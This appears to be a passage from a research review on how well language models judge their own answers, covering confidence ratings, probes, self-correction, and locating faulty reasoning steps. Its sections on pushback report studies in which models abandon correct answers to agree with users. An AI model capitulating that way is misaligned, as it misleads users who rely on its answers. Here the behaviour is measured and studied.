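In November 2026, Cacioli replaced the April results after finding scoring errors (*Screen Before You Interpret*). R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in the battery's free-text part. The testing software recorded each refusal as an answer that R1 kept and bet on, and the scorer then marked it as an error. As a result, R1 seemed to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones, with a correlation of −.80 between keeping an answer and the answer being right.

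The scorer had also marked many correct answers wrong because their notation differed from the key's, such as a formula for the golden ratio where the key had the name. In the free-text part, it had marked 168 answers wrong, but one regrade found 83 of them correct, and a stricter one found 73. Cacioli therefore dropped that part and kept the 452 two-option questions.

The correlation between L and K fell to .70, while the correlation between F and Fp stayed almost the same, at .98. Cacioli now describes F and Fp as near-duplicates by construction. The correlation between L and F moved from −.10 to −.65. Ignoring the sign, L and F, which are supposed to measure different faults, are now almost as strongly correlated as L and K, which are supposed to measure the same fault. With about 20 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of .70 runs from about .4 to .9, so the difference between .70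 and .65 is too small to interpret. Much of what L and F measure is probably a general readiness to keep answers, which would count as response bias in signal detection theory.

The new version also changed the rules for classifying models. A model is invalid if its choices clearly show a response set, such as keeping at least 95% of errors or withdrawing at least half of right answers. It is valid only if it withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. All other models are indeterminate. Random policies pass in only 2% to 4% of simulations under these rules, whereas the policy that keeps 80% of answers at random passed about half the time under the previous version.

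In April, Cacioli had called four of the 20 models invalid. The corrected count is one invalid, four indeterminate and 15 valid. Six of the models show how the classes differ:

| Model | Errors | Errors kept | Right answers withdrawn | AUROC of keeping | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 40% | 19% | .70 | Valid |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 90% | 0% | .55 | Valid |
| Gemma 3 1B | 138 | 59% | 30% | .55 | Valid |
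| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 52% | 38% | .55 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 96% | 4% | .50 | Indeterminate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | – | 95% | – | Invalid |

R1 is still invalid, but for a different reason. It withdrew nearly all of its answers, including all six errors, and the 24 it kept were all correct. Six errors are too few to tell whether its withdrawals depend on correctness, so there is no longer any evidence that it is more likely to withdraw correct answers than wrong ones.

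Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking went from invalid to indeterminate because they made few errors. Gemini kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which looks like a response set, but the 95% interval for its true rate extends down to 80%. To establish that a model keeps nearly all its errors, the rules require at least 35 errors if it keeps every one, and at least 139 if it keeps 95% of them. Accurate models rarely make that many errors on a few hundred questions, and they will make fewer as they improve unless researchers choose harder questions.

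A model's class depends on both the amount of evidence and the quality of the signal. Gemma 3 1B and GPT-5.4 nano have almost the same AUROC, but Gemma made 51 more errors, enough to make its weak signal detectable. When Cacioli reclassified the models on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 got their original class at least 90% of the time. He also finalized the new rules on the same data, so the classes describe these results but don't yet validate the method.

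L and Fp still help describe a weak signal. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same AUROC as the two smaller models, but it withdrew only three answers, all of them wrong, so a user could trust its rare withdrawals. GPT-5.4 nano's withdrawals are far less useful, since it withdrew 38% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* also compared judgements made before and after answering. In the free-text part, the model first chose whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. For 12 of the 20 models, this part gave a different validity profile from the questions where the model judged a finished answer. This was the closest the battery came to comparing distinct methods. But the result depends on the faulty scoring, and Cacioli has withdrawn it until someone regrades the answers. Even with correct grades, the two parts would differ in their questions as well as in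 the timing of the judgement.

### Choices compared with numeric ratings

A decision to keep or withdraw an answer is less similar to a confidence rating from 0 to 100 than to a bet, so agreement between the decision and the rating would be better evidence of a common construct. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, collected confidence ratings from 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions. Twenty of these models had also taken the battery.

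Across the 20 models, the AUROC from the battery's combined keep and bet choices had a rank correlation of .00 with the AUROC from numeric ratings. R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Thinking, whose choices had looked worst in April, had numeric-rating AUROCs of .745 to .769. Gemma 3 1B and 12B, both valid on the battery, had numeric-rating AUROCs of .498 and .505.

Noise in the numeric ratings is not a good explanation for the correlation of .00 between the two measures. The ratings' AUROCs correlated at .87 across models between random halves of the questions, and at .88 between two different samples of MMLU questions. The battery is probably less reliable, because its AUROCs are calculated from few errors. With only 20 models, the interval around the .00 correlation runs from about −.45 to .45, which rules out close agreement between the two measures but not moderate agreement.

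The comparison also can't isolate the effect of format. The battery's two-option questions on attention or social cognition differ from MMLU's academic questions, and a model might judge its answers well on one kind and badly on the other. Campbell and Fiske's design would need both formats on both sets of questions. The comparison shows only that a model's result on one combination of format and test is a poor guide to its result on the other.

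Turning confidence ratings into decisions to keep or withdraw an answer requires choosing a cutoff. The median model gave a rating of 90 or more on 91% of the MMLU questions. If a rating of 50 or more counts as keeping the answer, the screen classes 24 of the 33 models as invalid because they keep almost everything. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, it classes 28 or 29 as valid. The same ratings can therefore be useless at one cutoff and informative at another.

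Software errors affected these data too. GPT-oss-120B gave no readable rating on 980 of its 1,500 questions, and the program that extracted the ratings entered 50 for each of them. The first version of the atlas interpreted the resulting AUROC of .530 as a distinctive failure of self-monitoring. The AUROC was .800 on the 518 answers with a genuine rating, although those answers may not be typical of the rest.

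Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, reports a large disagreement between formats within a single model. Despite its name, the instrument is a set of five behavioural tests, which he gave to eight models:

- rating confidence from 1 to 10 on 24 questions with numeric answers
- finding errors in arguments
- judging whether a question can be answered
- rating confidence from 0 to 100 on 12 factual questions
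- finding the faulty step in a supplied solution

The second and fifth contain no question about confidence. Only the fourth met Oliveira's minimum for chance-corrected agreement among human participants, and none of the five met his full reliability standard.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the eight models on the first test (88 out of 100) and the worst on the fourth (41). Oliveira takes the 47-point gap as evidence that a model can make good confidence judgements within one task and poor ones across tasks. But the two tests use different scales. The first test's score is the correlation between confidence and correctness, rescaled so that 50 means no correlation. The fourth test's score starts from the squared error of the confidence ratings and subtracts penalties for ratings that vary too little. Without the penalties, Flash's 41 would be 60.

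Flash gave a confidence rating of 100 on 11 of the 12 factual questions and 95 on the other, so it clearly failed to vary its ratings. It is less clear how serious this failure was, because the scorer marked only four answers wrong, and one of those correctly named three Nobel laureates but included a middle initial that was missing from the key.

### Several formats on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used the same questions to compare three formats for expressing confidence. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics. In the first format, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, with one point for a right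 answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass.

Before the experiment, they had set a rank correlation of .60 as the minimum for treating the formats as interchangeable. The results were far below it:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | .126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | .247 |

Part of the reason is that 13,121 of the 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher, and a nearly constant score can't correlate strongly with anything. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* had found the same concentration at the top of the scale.

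Lack of variation doesn't explain everything, though. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-2(1-p)=3p-2$$

This is positive whenever *p* is above two thirds, so a model that really put its chance of being right at 90% or more should always answer. When the models gave such a rating, they passed 26.8% of the time. In those cases, at least one of the two replies, the rating or the decision to pass, did not reflect the model's probability of being right. These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

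Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with the output of a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question. They had trained the probe to predict whether the model's answers would vary, not whether an answer would be right. The low rank correlation between the two measures (.086) is therefore only limited evidence that they disagree about correctness.

Adjusting the scores separately for each combination of model and question set, so that they matched that combination's usual accuracy, raised the correlation to .83. Most of that increase came from differences in difficulty between the combinations, not from agreement about particular questions.

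### Self-ratings crossed with probes

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, come closest to a full multitrait-multimethod matrix of ratings and probes, although their constructs are wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity instead of correctness. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of 100 conversations, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 on each construct and recorded the score of a probe trained for the same construct. Ratings of different constructs correlated at .23 on average, while probe scores for different constructs correlated at −.10 before the question and .02 after it. The extra agreement among the ratings therefore probably comes from the way models answer rating questions, much like the halo effect in ratings of teachers. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in 9 of 32 cases, and random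 matching would give about 8. Asking for a rating also moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. A probe may likewise give a different score after a model is asked for its confidence, even if the model's answer hasn't changed.

### Confidence as a forecast of the model's next decision

Even if stated confidence is a mediocre guide to correctness, it may better predict whether a model will keep or withdraw its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that it would later have a choice about the answer. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know".

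Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence rating, one for predicting the later decision to keep or withdraw the answer and one for predicting correctness. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for the decision was higher by .16 on average. The probability the model gave its chosen answer showed no such difference. In the four models that did not reason before answering, this probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of .62 to .80, compared with .51 to .68 for the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues had found a similar gap in their earlier experiments on declining to answer (.63 to .75 for the probability, .53 to .60 for the ratings).

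The .16 doesn't by itself show that the ratings measure something other than correctness. If a model withdraws every answer it rates below 70 and keeps the rest, its ratings predict the decision with an AUROC of 1, regardless of how well they predict correctness. Kumaran acknowledges this, so he used linear regression to remove the part of the ratings that answer probability could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC .64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (.49). He concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit that is partly separate from any estimate of correctness.

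As with Lu's conflict cases, a single faulty estimate of correctness could also explain the result, if the model used it for both the rating and the decision. Removing answer probability would take out much of what the estimate got right and leave its mistakes, which would predict the decision but not correctness. The experiment shows that the rating and the decision share something that answer probability lacks, but it doesn't show whether that is a readiness to commit or an error about correctness.

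Similar wording in the two questions is a less likely explanation for the link between stated confidence and the decision to keep or withdraw an answer. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer, before the prompt mentioned committing or abstaining. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about .94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of about .66. Much of what determined the decision was therefore already present when the model finished answering.

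In models that reason before answering, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make. Answer probability in these models reflects only the last step, after the reasoning has settled most of the uncertainty. Stated confidence still predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness in nearly every test.

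## Whether models change wrong answers and keep right ones

To withdraw a wrong answer, a model only has to doubt it. To correct the answer, it also has to find the right one. Accuracy after a second attempt reflects both abilities, and it also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separated these factors for 29 models that reconsidered their answers without any new information. Two of the results, for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions, were:

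| Model | First answer | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | Right | 186 | 44 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | Wrong | 381 | 708 |
| Llama 70B, reading | Right | 2,762 | 159 |
| Llama 70B, reading | Wrong | 122 | 227 |

The 8B model corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The 70B model also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were right and it had few wrong ones to correct.

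If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

Accuracy rises only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) calls the break-even accuracy. It is 65% for the 8B model and 87% for the 70B model. A model with the 8B model's rates and a starting accuracy of 80% would lose about 8 points. Because the change in accuracy depends on the starting accuracy, it is weak evidence of whether a model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

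The table also doesn't distinguish wrong answers the model kept from those it replaced with another wrong answer. This doesn't matter for yes-or-no questions, where changing a wrong answer always corrects it. But on mathematics problems, the 8B model may have changed many more of its wrong answers than the 35% it corrected, so its correction rate could understate how well it chose which answers to change.

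How often a model changes wrong answers and keeps right ones depends on the procedure. Zhang found that more forceful instructions to switch answers on the reading questions led to more newly spoiled answers than newly corrected ones. In another run, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision. This stable score could look like confidence in the answers, but the software kept the original answer unless the model clearly asked for a change, and it did so by default in 432 cases.

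In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), models changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong on SAT questions, but up to 13.25% on two harder tests. These are shares of all answers, including initially wrong ones, so the rates among initially right answers must be higher.

 These are shares of all answers, so the rates among answers that started out right must be higher.

### Verdicts and second attempts on the same answers

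Kumaran and colleagues collected both verdicts and second attempts for the same answers. Gemma 3 27B first gave short answers to 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each by choosing one of ten phrases. In a separate prompt, the researchers gave it the question and its answer, and it replied "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct. They then gave it the verdict as well and asked for the right answer. They always took the model's most likely next token, so a better second answer could not come from random sampling.

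Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Most of the answers it rejected were wrong. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity was good (*d′* = 1.67), but it had a strong bias towards endorsing answers (*c* = −1.34).

*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar bias toward accepting answers in models that judged their own answers about medical images. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This ratio mostly measures bias, since it would be infinite for a verifier that accepted everything.

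Gemma's verdicts on its answers strongly predicted whether it changed them. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whatever the verdict had been. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The paper's significance test implies that Gemma corrected roughly 310 wrong answers (about 18% of them) and made roughly 40 right answers wrong (under 1%). This is good evidence that Gemma was selective about which answers it changed.

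The size of the gain is less certain. Many of the second answers were long, so the researchers used GPT-4o to grade both attempts. Its grades agreed with exact string matching on 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second ones. The researchers treat this as evidence against bias, but the 16% disagreement on second answers is over four times the gain of 3.7 points. String matching often fails on long answers, so GPT-4o may have been right in most of these cases, but the agreement rate can't show whether it was.

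### Planted wrong answers

The researchers also replaced Gemma's answers to 1,929 questions with wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, compared with 31% of plausible planted answers, 11% of clearly wrong ones on the right topic and 2% of unrelated ones. Its *d′* was 1.78 for its own answers and 2.57, 3.07 and 5.08 for the three kinds of planted answer, in the same order.

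A verdict-flip test that uses planted errors can therefore make a model look much better at detecting errors than it is at detecting its own. One reason is that Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly the first time, so it could often compare the planted answer with a correct one it could produce itself. When it changed a planted answer, the replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time.

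The planted answers can't show whether Gemma favours its own answers, because the prompt called them "the candidate's answer" instead of "your answer", so ownership and plausibility changed together. The measured bias moved towards neutral, from −1.14 to −.14, but this need not mean that Gemma became less ready to say "yes". The bias measure, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between right and wrong answers, and that midpoint moves when wrong answers become easier to reject. Gemma still accepted at least 97% of right answers in every condition, which is consistent with a nearly fixed threshold.

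### What the probes predicted

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. This state comes before the request for a verdict, so it can't reflect that request. They compared each probe with a baseline built from measures such as token probability and stated confidence:

| What the probe predicted | Answers | Probe AUROC | Baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
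| "Yes" or "no" verdict | All | .986 | .908 |
| "Yes" or "no" verdict | Wrong answers | .958 | .715 |
| Whether the model changed its answer | Wrong answers | .921 | .901 |
| Whether the new answer was right | Wrong answers that changed | .614 | .475 |

The .986 is an AUROC for predicting Gemma's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer was right. It supports the claim that the verdict was largely settled before Gemma was asked for it. The paper also concludes that the hidden state contains more information about accuracy than the model reports, but the AUROC doesn't show this. A probe could predict verdicts almost perfectly even if the verdicts were often mistaken, as Gemma's were on wrong answers. The probe's score correlated at .91 with the strength of the verdict and at only .46 with correctness, which is consistent with the probe mainly detecting self-judgement.

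The .921 also concerns what the model would do, and it is only slightly above the baseline. Only the .614 bears on successful correction, and it supports the much weaker claim that the state contains some information about whether a new attempt will work. In Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding AUROC was .679.

That information could partly be about the question. The researchers tried to rule this out by adding an estimate of how reliably Gemma could answer each question, based on 20 sampled answers. The probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer would be right, but the baseline's AUROC was already .915. This analysis must have included the many right answers that Gemma kept, so it doesn't isolate the 856 wrong answers that changed.

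A system whose only confidence signal is the probability of its chosen answer can still expect to be wrong, because even the likeliest answer may have a probability of only 30%. Kumaran and colleagues argue that such a system could never conclude that it was wrong, since the chosen answer always has the highest probability. Their better evidence is that, among wrong answers, token probability predicted the verdict hardly better than chance, while stated confidence predicted it with an AUROC of about .7. This matches Kumaran's result for decisions to keep or withdraw an answer.

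### Restoring one hidden state

To test whether Gemma uses the state at the line break, the researchers first removed the information about its answer by replacing the input vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. On 1,000 questions, this lowered Gemma's *d′* from 1.17 to .09, so its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer and let the model continue.

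Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised *d′* to .89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of it. Restoring some later positions had no effect, even though probes could predict the verdict from them. This is strong evidence that the state at the line break can guide the verdict.

Gemma did not depend on that state alone. Replacing it with an average barely changed *d′*, but replacing the last answer token's state at layer 22 reduced *d′* to −.21. At layer 27, removing the answer token's state left *d′* at .82 and removing both states left it at .31, so the two apparently carried overlapping information.

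The experiment doesn't establish that the model's state at the line break contains a judgement of the answer. The model can copy the answer itself into that state, and later layers could then judge it. The test also measured only verdicts, so it gives no causal evidence about what makes a second attempt succeed.

### Detection compared with correction

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested detection and correction separately on 500 of the harder problems from a grade-school mathematics benchmark. For each wrong solution, the model first had to say whether it was correct. In other prompts, the same model tried to correct it, with or without a hint about which step was wrong. The results were:

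| Model | Errors | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude corrected more errors than it detected, probably because the request to check each step led it to solve some problems again. A model can therefore correct an answer without first identifying it as wrong.

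The detection rates are much weaker evidence about whether these models recognise errors. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% could reflect an ability to tell wrong solutions from right ones or a tendency to call solutions incorrect, and Claude's 10.1% could reflect a tendency to call them correct. The correction test also omitted right solutions, so it can't show how many the models would have changed to wrong ones.

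Li calls it a paradox that DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the fewest errors. But DeepSeek's correction rate is based on 30 errors, and its 95% interval, from 6% to 35%, contains the other two models' rates. Li attributes the result to stronger models making deeper errors, in setting up a problem rather than in arithmetic. However, the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's published shares for each type of error (44%, 33% and 22%) are impossible with 30 errors but would fit nine.

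The abstract says that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek made eight corrections with hints and five without. The hints came from the models' own attempts to find the faulty step, so bad hints could have caused the decline in the other two. All three models are old as of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### Changes under pressure

When a user pushes back, a model may change its answer to agree with the user rather than to correct an error. In an early test called the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023, *Are You Sure?*) challenged ten models' answers on seven classification tasks. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

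Every model nevertheless changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its score fell by 6.4 points because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

Even this selectivity doesn't establish that a model recognises errors, because unstable answers are more likely to be wrong in the first place. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), models changed some of their answers when only the presentation of the items changed. On three data sets, wrong answers were 1.6 to 5.4 times as common among the changed answers as among all answers. Nobody had questioned those answers, so a study of pushback needs to show more than that models change wrong answers more often than right ones.

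Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, compared how two models changed right and wrong answers under four kinds of pushback. Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced 41.8% of its right trivia answers with wrong ones and corrected 12.5% of its wrong answers. The figures for Llama-3.2-1B were 43.1% and 14.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that these rates aren't symmetric, because a right answer can change to any of many wrong ones, while only one change corrects a wrong answer. The models may have changed wrong answers at least as often as right ones, but usually to other wrong answers.

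Llama also dropped 8.2% of its right answers without giving another, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. A table of kept and changed answers needs a separate category for these cases. Searching replies for the right answer is also an unreliable way to grade them, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the right answer, Mars, while rejecting it. This method made the models look 18 to 24 points less likely to give in than they were.

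### How much room the model has to reply

Lee found that the token limit on a reply can reverse the effect of pushback on accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and was then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When its reply was limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and changed 13.6% to wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

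The gain may have little to do with recognising an error. Lee took the first answer from the model's probabilities for the four letters, before it had written any reasoning, so the longer reply was its first chance to work through the question. Lee did not test whether the model would also improve if it could reason without being challenged.

Lee also examined whether correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones depend on a common signal. Lee trained a probe on the model's hidden state after the challenge but before the reply, to separate wrong answers that the model kept from those it corrected. The same probe was then used to predict which right answers the model would abandon. For Qwen3-4B, its AUROC across layers was .59 to .67 with short replies and .41 to .49 with long ones. A general readiness to change answers could partly explain the results with short replies. With long replies,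 whether the model changed its answer probably depended more on what it worked out while replying.

### Pushback with a matched control

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how often pushback itself causes models to change their answers. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, then subtracted the rate of change without the objection from the rate with it. They tested 11 recent models on moral questions and six of those models on arithmetic, where each answer is right or wrong.

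The arithmetic task described two counters that change over many rounds and asked whether one would end above or below a given number. The models sometimes gave right and sometimes wrong answers to the same question, so Huang and Zhang could subtract the effect of pushback on right answers from its effect on wrong answers for the same question. They call this difference the truth effect.

A model might also just return to the answer it usually gives. To cancel this tendency, they averaged the truth effect over questions that a model usually got right and questions it usually got wrong:

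$$\tau=\tfrac12\,(T_{\text{usually right}}+T_{\text{usually wrong}})$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the truth effect was +51.1 points when the user gave the opposite answer as an opinion, and +65.2 points when the user only said that the answer didn't seem right. The effect of the opinion was positive even on questions that Sonnet usually got wrong (+41.4), so a return to its usual answer can't explain the result. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of the opinion was −16.5 points, so Haiku abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

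The two models may have differed because Sonnet often recalculated after an objection, while Haiku usually changed its answer without visible work. Sonnet wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies when there was no pushback and in 70% to 91% of its replies to four of the six polite objections. Of the replies with new calculations, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer. Sonnet's result is therefore good evidence that it can find errors by recalculating when someone questions its answer, but it doesn't show that Sonnet had a signal of error before the user objected.

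A written argument can interfere with this checking. Sonnet corrected wrong answers 29 to 41 percentage points less often when the researchers included a full but faulty calculation than when they showed it only the wrong result, after allowing for changes without pushback. It still abandoned the faulty calculations far more often than correct ones (57% against 6% under one objection).

On the moral questions, Huang and Zhang found a clear case of method variance. The ranking of ten models by flip rate was similar across different strengths of opposing opinion (an average rank correlation of .82) and across different ways of disputing the answer without giving another (.88). But the average correlation between opinions and disputes was −.01, so a model's flip rate under one kind of pushback barely predicted its rate under the other. This correlation rose to .65 when the models had to answer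 yes or no instead of replying freely, but part of that came from a general shift towards "no" under pressure.

Some benchmarks also count justified changes as failures. *FIGS* (2026) found that 9 of 40 answers flagged as sycophantic by one benchmark were valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) avoids this by separately measuring how often models abandon right answers without evidence and how often they correct wrong ones when given evidence. These rates are useful for judging a model's conduct, but comparing them can't show whether the model knew which answers were wrong, because the feedback also differed between the two cases.

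### Following a confidence cue

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested whether a statement of confidence changes behaviour in the right cases. They stopped each reasoning model just before it finished reasoning, inserted a sentence saying that the model did or did not feel confident in its answer, and let it continue. The model could then answer the question itself or call a tool for help. They measured whether the model delegated, not whether it changed its answer.

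Across nine models and two sets of questions, the sentence expressing doubt led to a median of 20.6 points more delegation than the one expressing confidence. But only 42% of the changed decisions were correct, meaning the model delegated a question it had failed without the tool or answered one it had solved. This was 2 points better than choosing the same number of changes at random. The figure can be below 50% because most changes were towards the tool, while the models could solve most questions without it.

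The inserted sentence was the same whether or not the model could solve the question, so it contained no information about the model's competence. To change its decisions selectively, a model had to use information of its own to resist the sentence in some cases. A few models did so to some extent, and Qwen3-4B's changes on one set of questions were 18.8 points better than random. The larger hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, shifted their decisions by 53 to 70 points, but their changes were at most 4.6 points better than random.

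The experiment is strong evidence that words about confidence can control a decision. It is much weaker evidence that the models lack information about their competence, because in 17 of 18 tests without an inserted sentence, they delegated more often on questions they failed than on questions they solved, by a median of 5.6 points.

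## Finding the step where the reasoning went wrong

Naming the faulty step can be better evidence that a model knows it is wrong than judging the whole solution right or wrong, because it requires some response to the reasoning itself. But "the faulty step" has several definitions, and the step can differ between them, even for the same solution.

*Detection Is Not Enough* uses a grade-school problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. Here is an invented wrong solution:

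1. Her hens lay 16 eggs a day.
2. She uses 3 × 4 = 12 eggs herself.
3. That leaves 16 − 12 = 4 eggs to sell.
4. Check: 3 eaten, 4 baked and 4 sold make 16.
5. She makes 4 × 2 = 8 dollars a day.

| Definition of the faulty step | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First invalid step | 1 | The question says ducks, though nothing depends on it |
| Source of the error | 2 | Multiplying instead of adding leads to the wrong answer |
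| Point of no return | 3 | The model sometimes recovers after step 2 but never after step 3 |
| First visible inconsistency | 4 | 3 + 4 + 4 is 11, not 16 |

The third row assumes that the model does not recover after step 4. A better model might, and then the solution would have no point of no return. The fourth row assumes a checker that tests only the arithmetic, since one that compared each step with the question would flag the error sooner.

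The difference between the first two rows matters in long proofs, where small slips often come before the serious mistake. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read each proof to the end and mark both fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, and recoverable errors, which need only a minor correction. In the egg solution, the error in step 1 is recoverable and the one in step 2 is fatal.

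### Two ways to label steps

The definition also affects how researchers train verifiers. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, and training it requires examples of good and bad steps. Human labels are expensive, so many researchers instead restart a model partway through a solution and check whether it still reaches the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a quick way to find the error with these restarts. The researcher restarts from the middle, searches the second half if any continuation succeeds, and otherwise searches the first half. Repeating this narrows 16 steps to one in four rounds. In the egg solution, the search would return step 3, although the mistake is in step 2.

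Labels made this way can be wrong in both directions. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a correct step is labeled incorrect when the model fails to finish the problem, and a wrong step is labeled correct when the model later repairs it. *SCAN* (2025) explains that such labels estimate the continuing model's chance of success, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that the labels also change with how the continuations are sampled.

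*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared verifiers trained on different kinds of labels. Human labels gave the best results on ProcessBench, a benchmark where experts marked the first wrong step of each solution. Labels from continuations gave the worst, even with the most data. The order reversed when the verifiers chose the best of eight answers. The training sets also differed in other ways, but this reversal is what one would expect if the validity of a step and the chance of still succeeding are different constructs. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the verifier trained on large-scale step labels did best on ProcessBench, and one trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very badly.

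### Looking for the point of no return in hidden states

In October 2026, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested whether probes can find the point of no return (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*). Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems. About 20% of the smaller model's solutions and 17% of the larger one's were wrong. The researchers divided each wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. They restarted the model after roughly every second step, usually eight times from each point, and counted how often it reached the right answer.

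Let $V_t$ be the chance that a continuation from step *t* succeeds. A solution can get worse and then recover, so the definition uses the best chance at this step or any later one:

$$V_t^{*}=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}$$

The point of no return is the first step at which $V_t^{*}$ is .1 or less. There are three types of failure. In a capability gap, $V_t^{*}$ is already .1 or less before the model writes anything. In a near miss, it stays above .1 to the end. The remaining failures have a point of no return partway through. For the 8B model, about 53% of wrong solutions were capability gaps, 38% had a point of no return partway through and 9% were near misses.

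The first probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of .81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached .78 for the 4B model and .77 for the 8B model. The probe's lead was too consistent to be chance, but it was smaller than the .05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe used information from the hidden states.

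With a cutoff of .5, the probe missed 81% of the 8B model's solutions with a point of no return, 80% of its capability gaps and 47% of its near misses. The cutoff partly explains these high rates. Since 83% of all solutions were right, a well-calibrated probe with limited information would give most of them, including many wrong ones, a score above .5.

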